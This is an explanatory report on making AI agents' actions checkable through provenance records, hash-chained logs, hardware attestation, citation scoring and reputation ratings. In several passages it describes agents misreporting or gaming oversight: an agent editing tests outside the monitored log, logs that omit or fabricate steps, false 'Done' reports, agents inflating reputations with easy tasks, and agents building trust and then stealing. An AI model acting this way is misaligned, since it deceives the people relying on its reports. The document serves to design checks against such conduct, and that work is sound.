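Programs can exchange records like this only if they share a vocabulary. Many use the one in *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. The documentation for prov, a software library for the standard, explains its three basic categories. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or a program. Named relationships connect the three. The second test run *used* a particular version of the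 patch, and the test report *was generated by* that run, so a reader can trace the report back to the exact code the agent tested.

PROV predates today's AI agents and has no standard way to describe a prompt or a call to a model. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) added ways to describe both. In their scheme, each use of a tool links to the model calls that informed it, and each model call links to its prompt, its response, and the model's name, provider and settings. They designed it with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. A physics simulation scores the options for the next layer, and an agent built on GPT-4o picks one. A part can have thousands of layers, and each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can spoil the rest of the part. The links let a researcher start from a defect and work back to the prompt and scores behind it.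 The first version of the software recorded only the agent's name and identifier, although the scheme can also record the versions of the agent's tools.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, argues that provenance records should connect each model call to the rule that turned its output into an action, and then to the consequences of that action. Conventional records show that one task's output went into another, but not why the workflow took that path.

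A record of why an agent acted need not include the model's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out of the log, partly because it differs between providers and raises privacy problems. The log records the action the model proposed and, separately, the command that ran. These would differ if, for example, the agent asked for the full test suite and the surrounding software ran only part of it. Other fields cover policy checks, human approval, the effects of the action, the sources and code involved, and any agent that delegated the task.

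Agent logs have no settled standard yet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that another draft standard requires logs to record the requested action but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. If a log of the patch omitted these details, it would show that the agent edited a file but not which one.

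### Making a log tamper-evident

Someone who wanted to hide step 4 could delete its line from an ordinary text log. A tamper-evident log makes the deletion detectable by using a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint under SHA-256, the usual hash function.

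The recorder first writes each step in a fixed format, since the same facts in a different order would have a different hash. It then chains the steps together. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls agents' permissions from a separate machine, the hash of each row is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel i \parallel e_i),$$

where $H$ is SHA-256, $e_i$ is the entry, $i$ is its sequence number and $\parallel$ means that the pieces are joined. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the last hash, $h_5$, depends on all five steps.

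Next, the recorder signs $h_5$ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. Finally, the recorder sends a copy of $h_5$ somewhere the agent cannot change it, such as write-once storage.

If someone now deletes step 4, step 5 refers to a hash that no remaining row has. That person could recompute the hash of step 5 in a fraction of a second and, with the private key, sign the new log. Every check inside the log would then succeed, and only the outside copy of $h_5$ would reveal the change, because it would not match.

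Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. Their system also groups events into batches of 100 and combines the hashes of each batch in pairs, repeating this with the results until one hash remains. The table shows how many of the ten changes each version of the system detected.

| Change | Chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and outside copy |
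|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap two events | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Show a different version of the log to someone else | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash. It could not detect a second version of the log, since each version was consistent by itself. The perfect detection rate follows from how hashes work, so it is credible even though ten trials would normally be weak evidence for it.

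The batches also help with privacy, because an operator can show an auditor one event from a batch of 100 without disclosing the other 99. To prove that the event belongs to the batch, the operator needs to supply only seven other hashes. The system encrypts the content of events and stores it separately from the hashes. If the company loses the content, the hashes prove only that something existed.

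Recording an event added little overhead, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The researchers used a public blockchain for the outside copies, at a projected cost of \$2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network and \$6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider a blockchain worthwhile only when two organizations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the copies. For a company checking its own agents, write-once storage is enough.

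Regardless of how the records are stored, an attacker who takes over the machine can still rewrite events that the recorder has not yet copied out. If the recorder logs one event per second and copies them out in batches of 100, the attacker can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of events.

### Steps that never reached the log

Suppose instead that the agent edited the test file through a program the recorder does not monitor. The log would contain four steps with matching hashes and a valid signature. A careful reader might wonder why a test that failed in step 3 passed in the next run, but the hashes would not reveal the missing edit. Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that their system does not guarantee a complete log.

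An entry can also be false from the start. If the recorder writes "no failures" when the tests never ran, the chain protects that entry from later changes as well as it would a true one.

Zhao proves that better signatures cannot reveal what an agent left out of its own log. An agent that never edited a test can produce the same log as one that edited a test and omitted the edit. A rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases on the claim that the agent never edited a test. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable" unless it also has a record that the agent does not write and that would have captured the edit.

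Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. One authenticated log entry showing that the agent edited a test disproves the claim that it edited none, even if half the log is missing.

The proof makes the favorable assumption that an agent may leave actions out but never invents them. Zhao also describes an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over those records flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them.

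The user should therefore get the most important entries from a second source. A test server that the agent does not control can fetch the patch, run the tests and record the result. The code host can record every change the agent uploads. When the agent in Yang and colleagues' case reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong repository, the host's record would have shown where the work went.

Approvals need a second source too. In an example Zhao invented for teaching, a company requires a person to approve each outgoing email attachment, and its agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed one. But the company's authorization server, which issues the permissions, has no record of an approval for that recipient and file. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the rule despite the confirmation in the chat log. If the server's log for that hour is lost, there is no way to tell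 whether it did. Nobody has yet tested Zhao's method on real agents.

From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require the first group of high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, Article 12 does not specify which records would be enough to check a particular claim.

### Attesting which model or code ran

The model's name in a log is just another entry, and the operator could have written a different one. Attestation replaces the operator's word with evidence from the hardware. It relies on a protected part of a processor known as a trusted execution environment:

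1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The processor hashes the program as it loads.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of a published version of the program.

To attest a model, the hash would have to cover the file containing its parameters as well as the code that runs it.

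A hash of the model in the provenance record would help the user apply the agent's track record. The 35 correct patches out of 50 came from a particular version of the model, and a vendor might replace that version without changing the product's name. A matching hash would show that the same model wrote the new patch, but not that the patch is correct, since that model also wrote the 15 incorrect patches.

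Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, using attestation to make logs more complete. If all of an agent's actions pass through one gateway, the verifier could confirm that the gateway was running published code that records everything. The remaining risks would include a stolen attestation key and actions that bypass the gateway. Standards for this use of attestation are at an early stage. One IETF draft on auditing agents includes attestation as an option, and another, *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), builds on attestation concepts.

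### An accurate record of a wrong answer

A patch may be wrong even if its log is complete and authentic and the right model ran. An agent that signs a log for every patch will have valid signatures on good and bad patches alike, so a valid signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the user's confidence stays at 70%. *The PROV Data Model*, in the prov documentation, similarly describes PROV as capturing someone's account of what happened rather than an absolute truth. Two people can record conflicting accounts that are both valid PROV.

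The same problem affected chatbots' answers about the November 2026 US elections. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that *The Washington Post* asked six companies' chatbots for a voter guide for an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75%. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former Google manager, had built the site by using AI agents to gather information from the web on thousands of candidates.

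The reporters found many errors on it. It credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and listed the wrong committee posts for several members of Congress.

A link from Copilot's answer to the Ballot Brief would be accurate provenance, because a reader who followed it would find the claim about Husted there, as Copilot had reported it. But the claim was wrong, and finding that out required a different source, such as the official record of the vote.

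Citations may even have helped these sites gain influence. Jacob Loukota, who runs a similar site, thinks chatbots favour it because it lists its sources. Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, concludes that the chatbots selected sources for their structure instead of their reliability. A propagandist can easily exploit this by adding footnotes to a false page.

After the newspaper shared its results with OpenAI, ChatGPT's citation rate for the site fell to 4%. Anthropic's Claude first relied on established nonprofit guides but began linking to the site often in the second round of tests. The site may have had so little competition partly because faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, a long-established guide with about 90 staff, had been blocking ChatGPT.

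### How often citations lead to good sources

A citation can fail because the page doesn't support the claim, or because the page supports the claim but is wrong. If 90% of an agent's citations supported their claims and 90% of the supporting pages were right, a reader could rely on only 81% of the cited claims. A program or a judge can check for the first kind of failure by comparing the claim with the page, but checking for the second requires evidence from outside the page.

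Recent measurements mostly concern the second kind. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from the newspaper's tests and found frequent errors, often because a chatbot had cited a site that contained incorrect information and seemed to be partly AI-generated. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University whom they interviewed, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources that chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment. States United Democracy Center's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information Less Than 50%* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time. These two percentages show how often a reader would need to look beyond the cited page, not how often the chatbots were wrong, since AI-written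 and unofficial pages can be accurate.

### Turning a record into a check

A provenance record is useful mainly because it makes other checks possible. If an agent's log includes the hash of the patch from the last test run, the user can hash the patch they received and compare the two. If the hashes differ, the agent changed the code after testing it, and the test result does not apply to the submitted version.

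If they match, the user can run the same tests on a clean copy of the program. A pass the user has confirmed is much stronger evidence than the agent's report of one. The rerun would also have undone the edit in step 4, if the user took the tests from the original project.

The log can also show how many times the agent tried, which matters because a pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the 35th.

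Replaying the agent's decisions is harder than rerunning its tests, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt and its provider may have updated it since the original run. The log therefore needs to contain the model's responses. The user can then repeat each command the agent issued and check whether it has the recorded effect, without querying the model again.

Records are especially useful after someone finds a mistake. If the agent consulted an outdated copy of the billing rules, the company can use PROV-style links to find every other patch that used the same copy. Souza and colleagues designed their scheme for this kind of question, including where bad data came from and which later results it affected. The log's format affects how easily investigators can find what they need. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log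 for safety checks on a destructive command and got 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant match. They had planted the incident and written the searches themselves, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller benefit.

The same links show when two opinions are not independent. If two reviewing models approve the patch and their records show that both relied on the outdated rules, the second approval adds little. A voter who got the same answer from ChatGPT and Copilot should count it as one piece of evidence if both took it from the Ballot Brief.

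### Scoring sources by fixed rules

Nobody can open every source an agent cites, so some of the checking has to be automatic. Ordinary software can check whether a link works, whether a quotation appears in the cited document and whether the document has changed since the agent read it. A judge can then assess whether the passage supports the claim. Kumar and colleagues found that judges do this far better when they can see the document.

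Judging whether the source itself is reliable is harder. Chua suggests writing down the steps a determined fact-checker would take, so that a program can follow them. These steps would include finding out when a site began, who works there, who links to it and how it handles corrections. People could then read an audit trail showing why a site got its score and challenge the decision.

A 2026 simulation tested a much simpler version of this idea with a system named Ancestor. Each citation started with 100 points and lost points for its age, features of its web domain, a place on a list of known problem sites, or suspicious content. Ancestor rejected any citation that scored below a threshold. In the first run, it accepted all 100 citations in a set that a person had checked, and their average score was 96.59.

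The second run drew 100 times at random from 50 genuine and 50 fabricated citations, and about 52 of the draws were fabricated. The program rejected 19 of the fabricated citations and accepted the other 33, a false-pass rate of about 63%. If 70% of an agent's citations were genuine, acceptance by this program would raise the probability that a citation was genuine only to about 79%. A rejection was much more informative, because the program rejected no genuine citations.

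Real sources would probably be harder to score. The designer wrote the fabricated citations by hand, and their ages differed from those of the genuine ones, so the two groups may have been easier to separate. Most rejections came from obvious signs, such as conspiracy-related wording. False health claims without those signs often passed, and a tidy site like the Ballot Brief might well have too. The failures were easy to diagnose because the program recorded every penalty. The record showed that the accepted fabrications had lost too few points and that no content rule had caught them. A developer could add a rule for those cases and measure whether it also rejected good sources.

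### Cryptographic proof of an agent's claims

Sometimes the other party will not disclose its records at all. A supplier's agent may claim that its steel has a low carbon footprint but refuse to share the accounts that would prove it. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes research on this problem that relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data.

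In Kleppmann's example, the steel company would download its bank transactions and use a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that they came from the bank. It would link each payment to a digital invoice. From these records, it could prove that it had bought a lot of green hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke, the coal-based fuel used in conventional steelmaking. It would also have to prove that it was not reselling another producer's steel.

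Most of this is still a plan. The centre began in October 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British research funder. ARIA's wider programme on trust between agents, *Scaling Trust*, has nearly £50 million. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* presents the hypothesis that such proofs will let agents reach agreements they could not reach otherwise. The researchers intend to test this with prototypes built on language models, and hope to find ways for agents to prove their reasoning.

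*Emission Impossible*, an earlier paper by Kleppmann and a doctoral student, has a narrower result. It shows how a data-centre operator could prove to each customer the carbon emissions from that customer's computing. To keep the problem manageable, they counted only emissions from electricity, not from manufacturing the hardware.

Like signed logs, these proofs are weak when the underlying records are incomplete. A genuine bank statement with no payments for coke doesn't rule out payments from another account, so the proof also has to show that no such account exists.

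In principle, a vendor could use the same kind of proof to show that the user's patch passed a confidential test suite without revealing the tests. The user would then know for certain that the patch had passed, but would still need to know how many incorrect patches the suite lets through.

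## Ratings built from track records

The user's remaining evidence is the agent's track record of 35 correct patches out of 50, which has so far served as a prior of 70%. A plain percentage summarizes a record this long reasonably well, but it works badly for short records and doesn't reflect how old the results are or how hard the tasks were.

### From outcomes to a rating

Suppose one agent has fixed 48 of 50 bugs and another has fixed 3 of 3. Plain percentages would put the second agent first, at 100% against 96%. The beta estimate corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record:

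$$\text{rating} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}.$$

An agent with 48 successes in 50 trials gets 49/52, or 94%, and an agent with 3 in 3 gets 4/5, or 80%. The correction barely changes the rating of the user's agent, which gets 36/52, or 69%.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if we assume, before any results come in, that every success rate $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability of each rate is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$. This is a beta distribution with mean $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The distribution also shows how uncertain the rating is. There is a 5% chance that the first agent's true success rate is below 88%, and a 5% chance that the second agent's is below 47%.

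The starting assumption matters when records are short. A marketplace whose typical agent is right 70% of the time could start each newcomer with ten imaginary results, seven successes and three failures. The agent with 3 of 3 would get a rating of 77%, and the agent with 48 of 50 would get 92%.

A rating is also only as good as the check that produced the outcomes. Suppose the marketplace counts a patch as correct when it passes tests that approve 98% of correct patches and 64% of wrong ones. These rates are the worst case implied by the SWE-bench audit of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that is right 70% of the time would then have about 88% of its patches counted as correct. More results would make that figure more precise but no closer to 70%.

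#### Agents that state probabilities

If an agent attaches a probability to each patch, its rating should depend on those probabilities too. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does this by averaging the squared errors:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that patch $i$ is correct, and $o_i$ is 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that states 90% scores 0.01 if the patch is correct and 0.81 if it isn't.

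Under this rule, an agent that exaggerates its confidence gets a worse expected score. If the true chance of success is $q$, stating $p$ gives an expected score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is lowest (best) when $p = q$. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21 on average. If it always states 95%, it scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

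An agent also gets a better score if it can tell its good patches from its bad ones. Suppose it gives 36 of its 50 patches a 90% chance of being correct, and 32 of them are, and gives the other 14 a 20% chance, and 3 of them are. Its success rate is still 70%, but its Brier score falls to 0.12. These probabilities would be much more useful than the estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, which were nearly the same for correct and incorrect patches.

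#### Old results

Agents change, so recent results usually deserve more weight. One method multiplies the running totals of successes and failures by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new result. Suppose an agent got 40 patches right in a row and then, after an update, only 5 of the next 10. The ordinary beta estimate is 88%. Multiplying by 0.9 at each step lowers it to about 64%, much closer to the agent's 50% success rate since the update.

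Discounting older results limits how much evidence the rating can draw on. With a multiplier of 0.9, the weights add up to at most 10 results, so even an agent that never fails cannot get above 11/12, or about 92%. A user who needs to tell a 99% agent from a 95% agent has to give older results more weight.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) keep two numbers for each agent: its average score and the depth of the record behind it, with older activity counting for less. Users can then see whether a high score comes from three jobs or three hundred.

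#### Difficulty

An agent can raise its success rate by choosing easier work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, warns that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The table shows how misleading the overall success rate can be when agents do this.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Display bugs | 43 of 45 (96%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
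| Concurrency bugs | 1 of 5 (20%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All bugs | 44 of 50 (88%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Agent B did better on both kinds of bug but has the lower overall rate, because most of its work was on concurrency bugs. Applying each agent's rates to an equal mix of the two kinds gives 58% for A and 80% for B.

With many kinds of task, a rating system can estimate difficulty from the results themselves. A standard model from educational testing gives each agent an ability $a$ and each task a difficulty $d$, and sets the chance of success at

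$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

An agent with an ability of 1 would solve a task of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a task of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. Estimating ability and difficulty requires several agents to attempt the same tasks, or at least comparable ones. If only one agent ever tries to fix a company's private bug, a failure could mean that the bug was hard or that the agent was weak.

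### Ratings built from reviews

Two agents can both be rated 90% for different reasons. One may have passed hidden tests on 90% of its patches, while the other may have pleased 90% of its clients. The second rating is an aggregate of peer opinions, even if the clients are people, and it has the weaknesses of those opinions.

If the reviewers approve 96% of correct patches and 75% of incorrect ones, like the typical judge in the Singapore study, an agent that is right 70% of the time would get a rating of about 90%, and one that is right half the time would get about 86%. The 20-point difference in accuracy would shrink to about four points in the ratings, and thousands of extra reviews would not widen it.

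Unlike hidden test suites, reviews can also come from competitors who want to damage an agent's reputation. Tomašev and colleagues describe "reputation sabotage", in which a client gives a competitor's agent a legitimate task and then falsely reports that it failed.

Many real ratings mix the two kinds of evidence. Tomašev and colleagues consider, among other designs, a tamper-proof ledger of completed tasks. It would record facts such as the time taken and whether the task succeeded, along with the client's judgment of the work's quality. They point out that some errors come to light only long after a client has accepted the work, and propose lowering the agent's score retroactively when this happens. An accepted patch therefore shouldn't yet count as a correct one. Users could see the difference if the record stored the date and the kind of check behind each outcome.

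Reviews are still the right evidence for some questions, such as whether an agent's explanations are easy to follow, because clients' opinions measure that almost directly.

### What happened on ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for agents on blockchains, which are public databases that many independent computers maintain together. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number, its Reputation Registry stores client feedback, and its Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of agents' work. Anyone can register an agent or leave feedback without a central company's permission. The contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

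Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Their sample has 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. None of these blockchains yet had the Validation Registry, which would hold checked outcomes, so the system relied only on clients' opinions.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
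|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers suspected of being Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
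| Median cost of one feedback record | \$0.055 | \$0.0042 | \$0.0027 |

#### Placeholder agents

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file describing them, and few owners added one after the first day. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but hardly any declared a service that a client could use. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 77% used one of 50 texts or a near-copy.

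Some of this has an innocent explanation. Reserving a name before launching a product is normal, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. One account transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are working. The number has kept growing, and an updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026.

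#### Scores on different scales

A feedback record contains a number and up to two labels that describe what the number measures. The standard deliberately leaves both open, so clients have used them for star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue. Clients can also use different scales under the same label. Among the 19 Ethereum records labelled "review", the median was 4 but a quarter of the values were 86 or higher, which suggests that some clients were rating out of 5 and others out of 100. If one client gives an agent 4 out of 5 and another gives it 90 out of 100, the average of the two numbers is 47, which doesn't reflect either client's opinion.

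#### Feedback without evidence

Clients can attach proof of payment or a link to the task they are reviewing, but almost none did. Some may have used an agent without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer had ever sent USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, on Base by the method that x402 uses. x402 is a protocol that lets agents pay for web services. Only 6.2% of reviewers had, and the other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the feedback. Some of them may have used free services or paid in another way, but nothing in the public record shows that they dealt with the agents they rated.

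#### The cost of moving a score

The standard's built-in summary is a plain average, and the registry accepts numbers as large as $10^{38}$. To move an agent with $n$ ratings and an average of $m$ to a target $\tau$, an attacker therefore needs only one record with the value

$$(n+1)\tau - nm.$$

The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

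Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick but would leave a slower one. The attacker can submit several perfect scores, and the number needed to reach $\tau$ is

$$n \times \frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau},$$

rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four perfect scores to reach 90. Among agents rated on a 0–100 scale, the typical one needed only one, because most agents had few ratings. So the median cost of pushing an agent past 90 was the cost of one record, from \$0.0027 on Base to \$0.055 on Ethereum. On Base, the median agent had received \$0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, about 259 times the cost of the attack.

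#### Suspected Sybil reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities to distort votes or ratings. ERC-8004 stops an agent's owner from reviewing the agent, but the rule applies only to the owner's registered addresses. An owner can send a little money to a new address and write the review from there.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordination among reviewers by tracing who first sent money to each one, and flagged those who shared a source. They flagged nine in ten reviewers on Base. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, since two strangers may have received their first funds from the same company. But the behaviour of the largest groups also suggests coordination. Their members worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels, and one reviewer on Base left 1,181 records about a single agent.

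Removing the flagged reviews left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no reviews. Among agents that still had some, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain.

Since anyone can buy a high score for a few cents or less, its ratio in the odds rule is probably close to 1.

### Repairing open ratings

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard:

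1. Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it.
2. Give each label a fixed unit and range, and create a standard label for the overall rating.
3. Replace the average with a median or trimmed mean, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute.
4. Require each review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example with a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose.
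6. Group reviewers by who funded them or by verified identity, and cap each group's influence.

Other developers have built parts of this. One version of the software limits ratings to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa computes its own score for agents on Base. Nobody has tested the six changes together, which the researchers leave to future work.

Some of the changes would achieve little alone. A median resists a few extreme values, but an attacker who supplies more than half of the ratings controls it. An agent on Base has about four ratings on average, so five fake ones would be enough, at a cost of about 1.4 cents. Proof of payment is stronger, but an owner can pay their own agent from a second account and get the money back, minus fees. Even a genuine payment shows only that the client bought a patch, not that the patch worked. The last two changes matter most because they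 make false identities more expensive.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money a buyer can lose, which avoids the problem of computing a trustworthy score. Each agent sets a limit on how much money it will trust each agent it knows with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest one up to \$10. The dishonest agent can create thousands of false identities that trust each other without limit, but every payment from the honest agents to any of them must pass through one of the two \$10 links. Together, the honest agents can never have more than \$20 at risk at one time.

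The system reserves part of each limit while a payment is pending. The reserved amount becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied and is lost if the buyer reports a failure. In tests of a prototype with up to 10,000 simulated false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under a policy that trusted each identity's public score, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

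The protection blocks many honest payments while the network is small. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, even the loosest settings allowed only half of the sampled payments. The limit also covers losses only at a single moment, not those that add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a bad result before the deadline, the system treats the payment as neutral and restores the limit, so the seller can do it again. This is a serious weakness for software, where a wrong patch can look fine for months.

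### Why a good record may not predict the next patch

An agent's next patch may be much worse than its track record suggests, even if every outcome in the record is genuine and nobody has tampered with the rating.

The agent may no longer be the system that earned the track record. A vendor may have rewritten its instructions or replaced its model. A hash in the provenance record would reveal a model replacement. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can replace the agent's description file while its old reviews stay attached. The owner can also transfer the identity, which is a token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's reputation without its software. A user who knows of such a change could give the old record less weight. If the 35 successes in 50 count as 7 in 10 after an update, and the new version gets 4 of its first 10 patches right, the beta estimate is 55%. Counting the old results in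 full would give 65%.

The next task may also differ from the earlier ones. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes an invented agent with a 92% success rate on 500 debugging tasks, and a newer one with 88% on 50 debugging tasks and 85% on 30 security audits. A single score based on all past work would favour the first agent for a security audit, even though its debugging record is little evidence of how well it would do one and the second agent's record includes direct evidence from 30 audits.

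Agents can also escape a bad record if new identities are easy to create. The beta estimate gives an agent with no history a rating of 50%, so an agent whose rating has fallen to 30% can improve it by starting again under a new name. Giving newcomers the lowest rating would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize honest newcomers.

An owner can also run the same agent under many identities at once and keep the lucky ones. If the agent is right half the time and runs under 32 identities, on average one of them will get its first five patches right, which gives that identity a rating of 86%. The owner can drop the other 31, and a user who sees only the remaining one has no way to know about them.

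### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

An agent may also behave well on small jobs to win a large one and then cheat. Gatta and colleagues show mathematically that a good reputation can encourage such cheating, even though it gives the agent more to lose.

In this model, an agent with a better and longer record attracts more business. The agent handles business worth $v$ in each period and earns a fee of $f$ per dollar. Instead of working honestly, it can steal a share $\theta$ of the money its clients have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. The agent values a dollar in the next period as much as $\beta$ dollars now, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

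The simplest case is one in which reputation changes very slowly. An agent that stays honest forever then earns

$$fv + \beta fv + \beta^2 fv + \dots = \frac{fv}{1-\beta}.$$

An agent that steals gets $\theta v$ immediately, plus an amount $K$, which is the value of its new identity minus the cost of setting it up. $K$ doesn't depend on how good the old reputation was. The advantage of stealing is therefore

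$$\left(\theta - \frac{f}{1-\beta}\right)v + K.$$

If the expression in brackets is positive, stealing becomes more attractive as $v$ grows. A better reputation increases $v$, so it increases the temptation to cheat.

Suppose, using numbers from the paper, that the agent can steal 70% of the money it handles, earns a fee of 6%, and values the next period at 90% of the current one. The expression in brackets is $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$. Business is measured on a scale where the best possible reputation brings in 1. On that scale, a new identity costs 0.05 to set up and attracts business of 0.01, so $K$ is about −0.045. Stealing pays once $v$ is above about 0.45. Below that level the agent does better by staying honest, so its clients would see good conduct until it became successful.

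The result depends heavily on the price of a new identity. Stealing would be profitable for an agent with any business if a new identity were free, and never profitable if it cost 0.2. The result also depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent valued the next period at 95% of the current one, the expression in brackets would be $0.7 - 1.2$, and a better reputation would make the agent more honest.

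A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can also change the result. With the original numbers, a deposit of about 8% of the business the agent handles would remove the incentive to steal at every level, assuming that tying up the money costs the agent 3% of the deposit each period. But deposits make honest work less profitable. In the model, agents that stay honest put less effort into quality when the required deposit is higher. They also put in less effort when their score is already high, because they have less to gain from raising it.

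Gatta and colleagues also solve the model numerically for faster-changing reputations, where the simple formula becomes less accurate. They have no data from real markets. The model also assumes that the agent, or whoever controls it, calculates what is most profitable, so it applies to deliberate theft but doesn't cover unintentional bugs. The model would matter to the user if accepting patches from a trusted agent also meant giving it access to the payment system.

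The model also shows a weakness in the beta estimate. If an agent completes 500 jobs and then steals from its next client, its rating falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%, because the formula counts the theft as one failure among 501 jobs. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating becomes more attractive when an agent keeps more of its reputation afterwards. A rating system should therefore record theft separately from ordinary mistakes and penalize it much more heavily.

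### Three proposed designs

AgentReputation would give each agent a separate record, or "card", for each kind of work. Each entry would store the task, the outcome, the date and the strength of the check. Stronger and more recent checks would count for more. In the security audit example, the first agent's 500 debugging tasks would not count. If it had also passed 10 audits but only automated scanners had checked them, those would count for little. A separate field would record disputes and penalties. A violation would lower the score directly and lead to stricter checks on later work.

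Chishti and colleagues rank checks from weak to strong but leave open how to turn the ranking into numbers. The true-pass and false-pass rates would be a natural choice. Using separate cards also leaves less data on each one. With 35 successes in 50, the agent's true success rate probably lies between 56% and 81%. With only 7 successes in 10 on a card, the range would be 39% to 89%.

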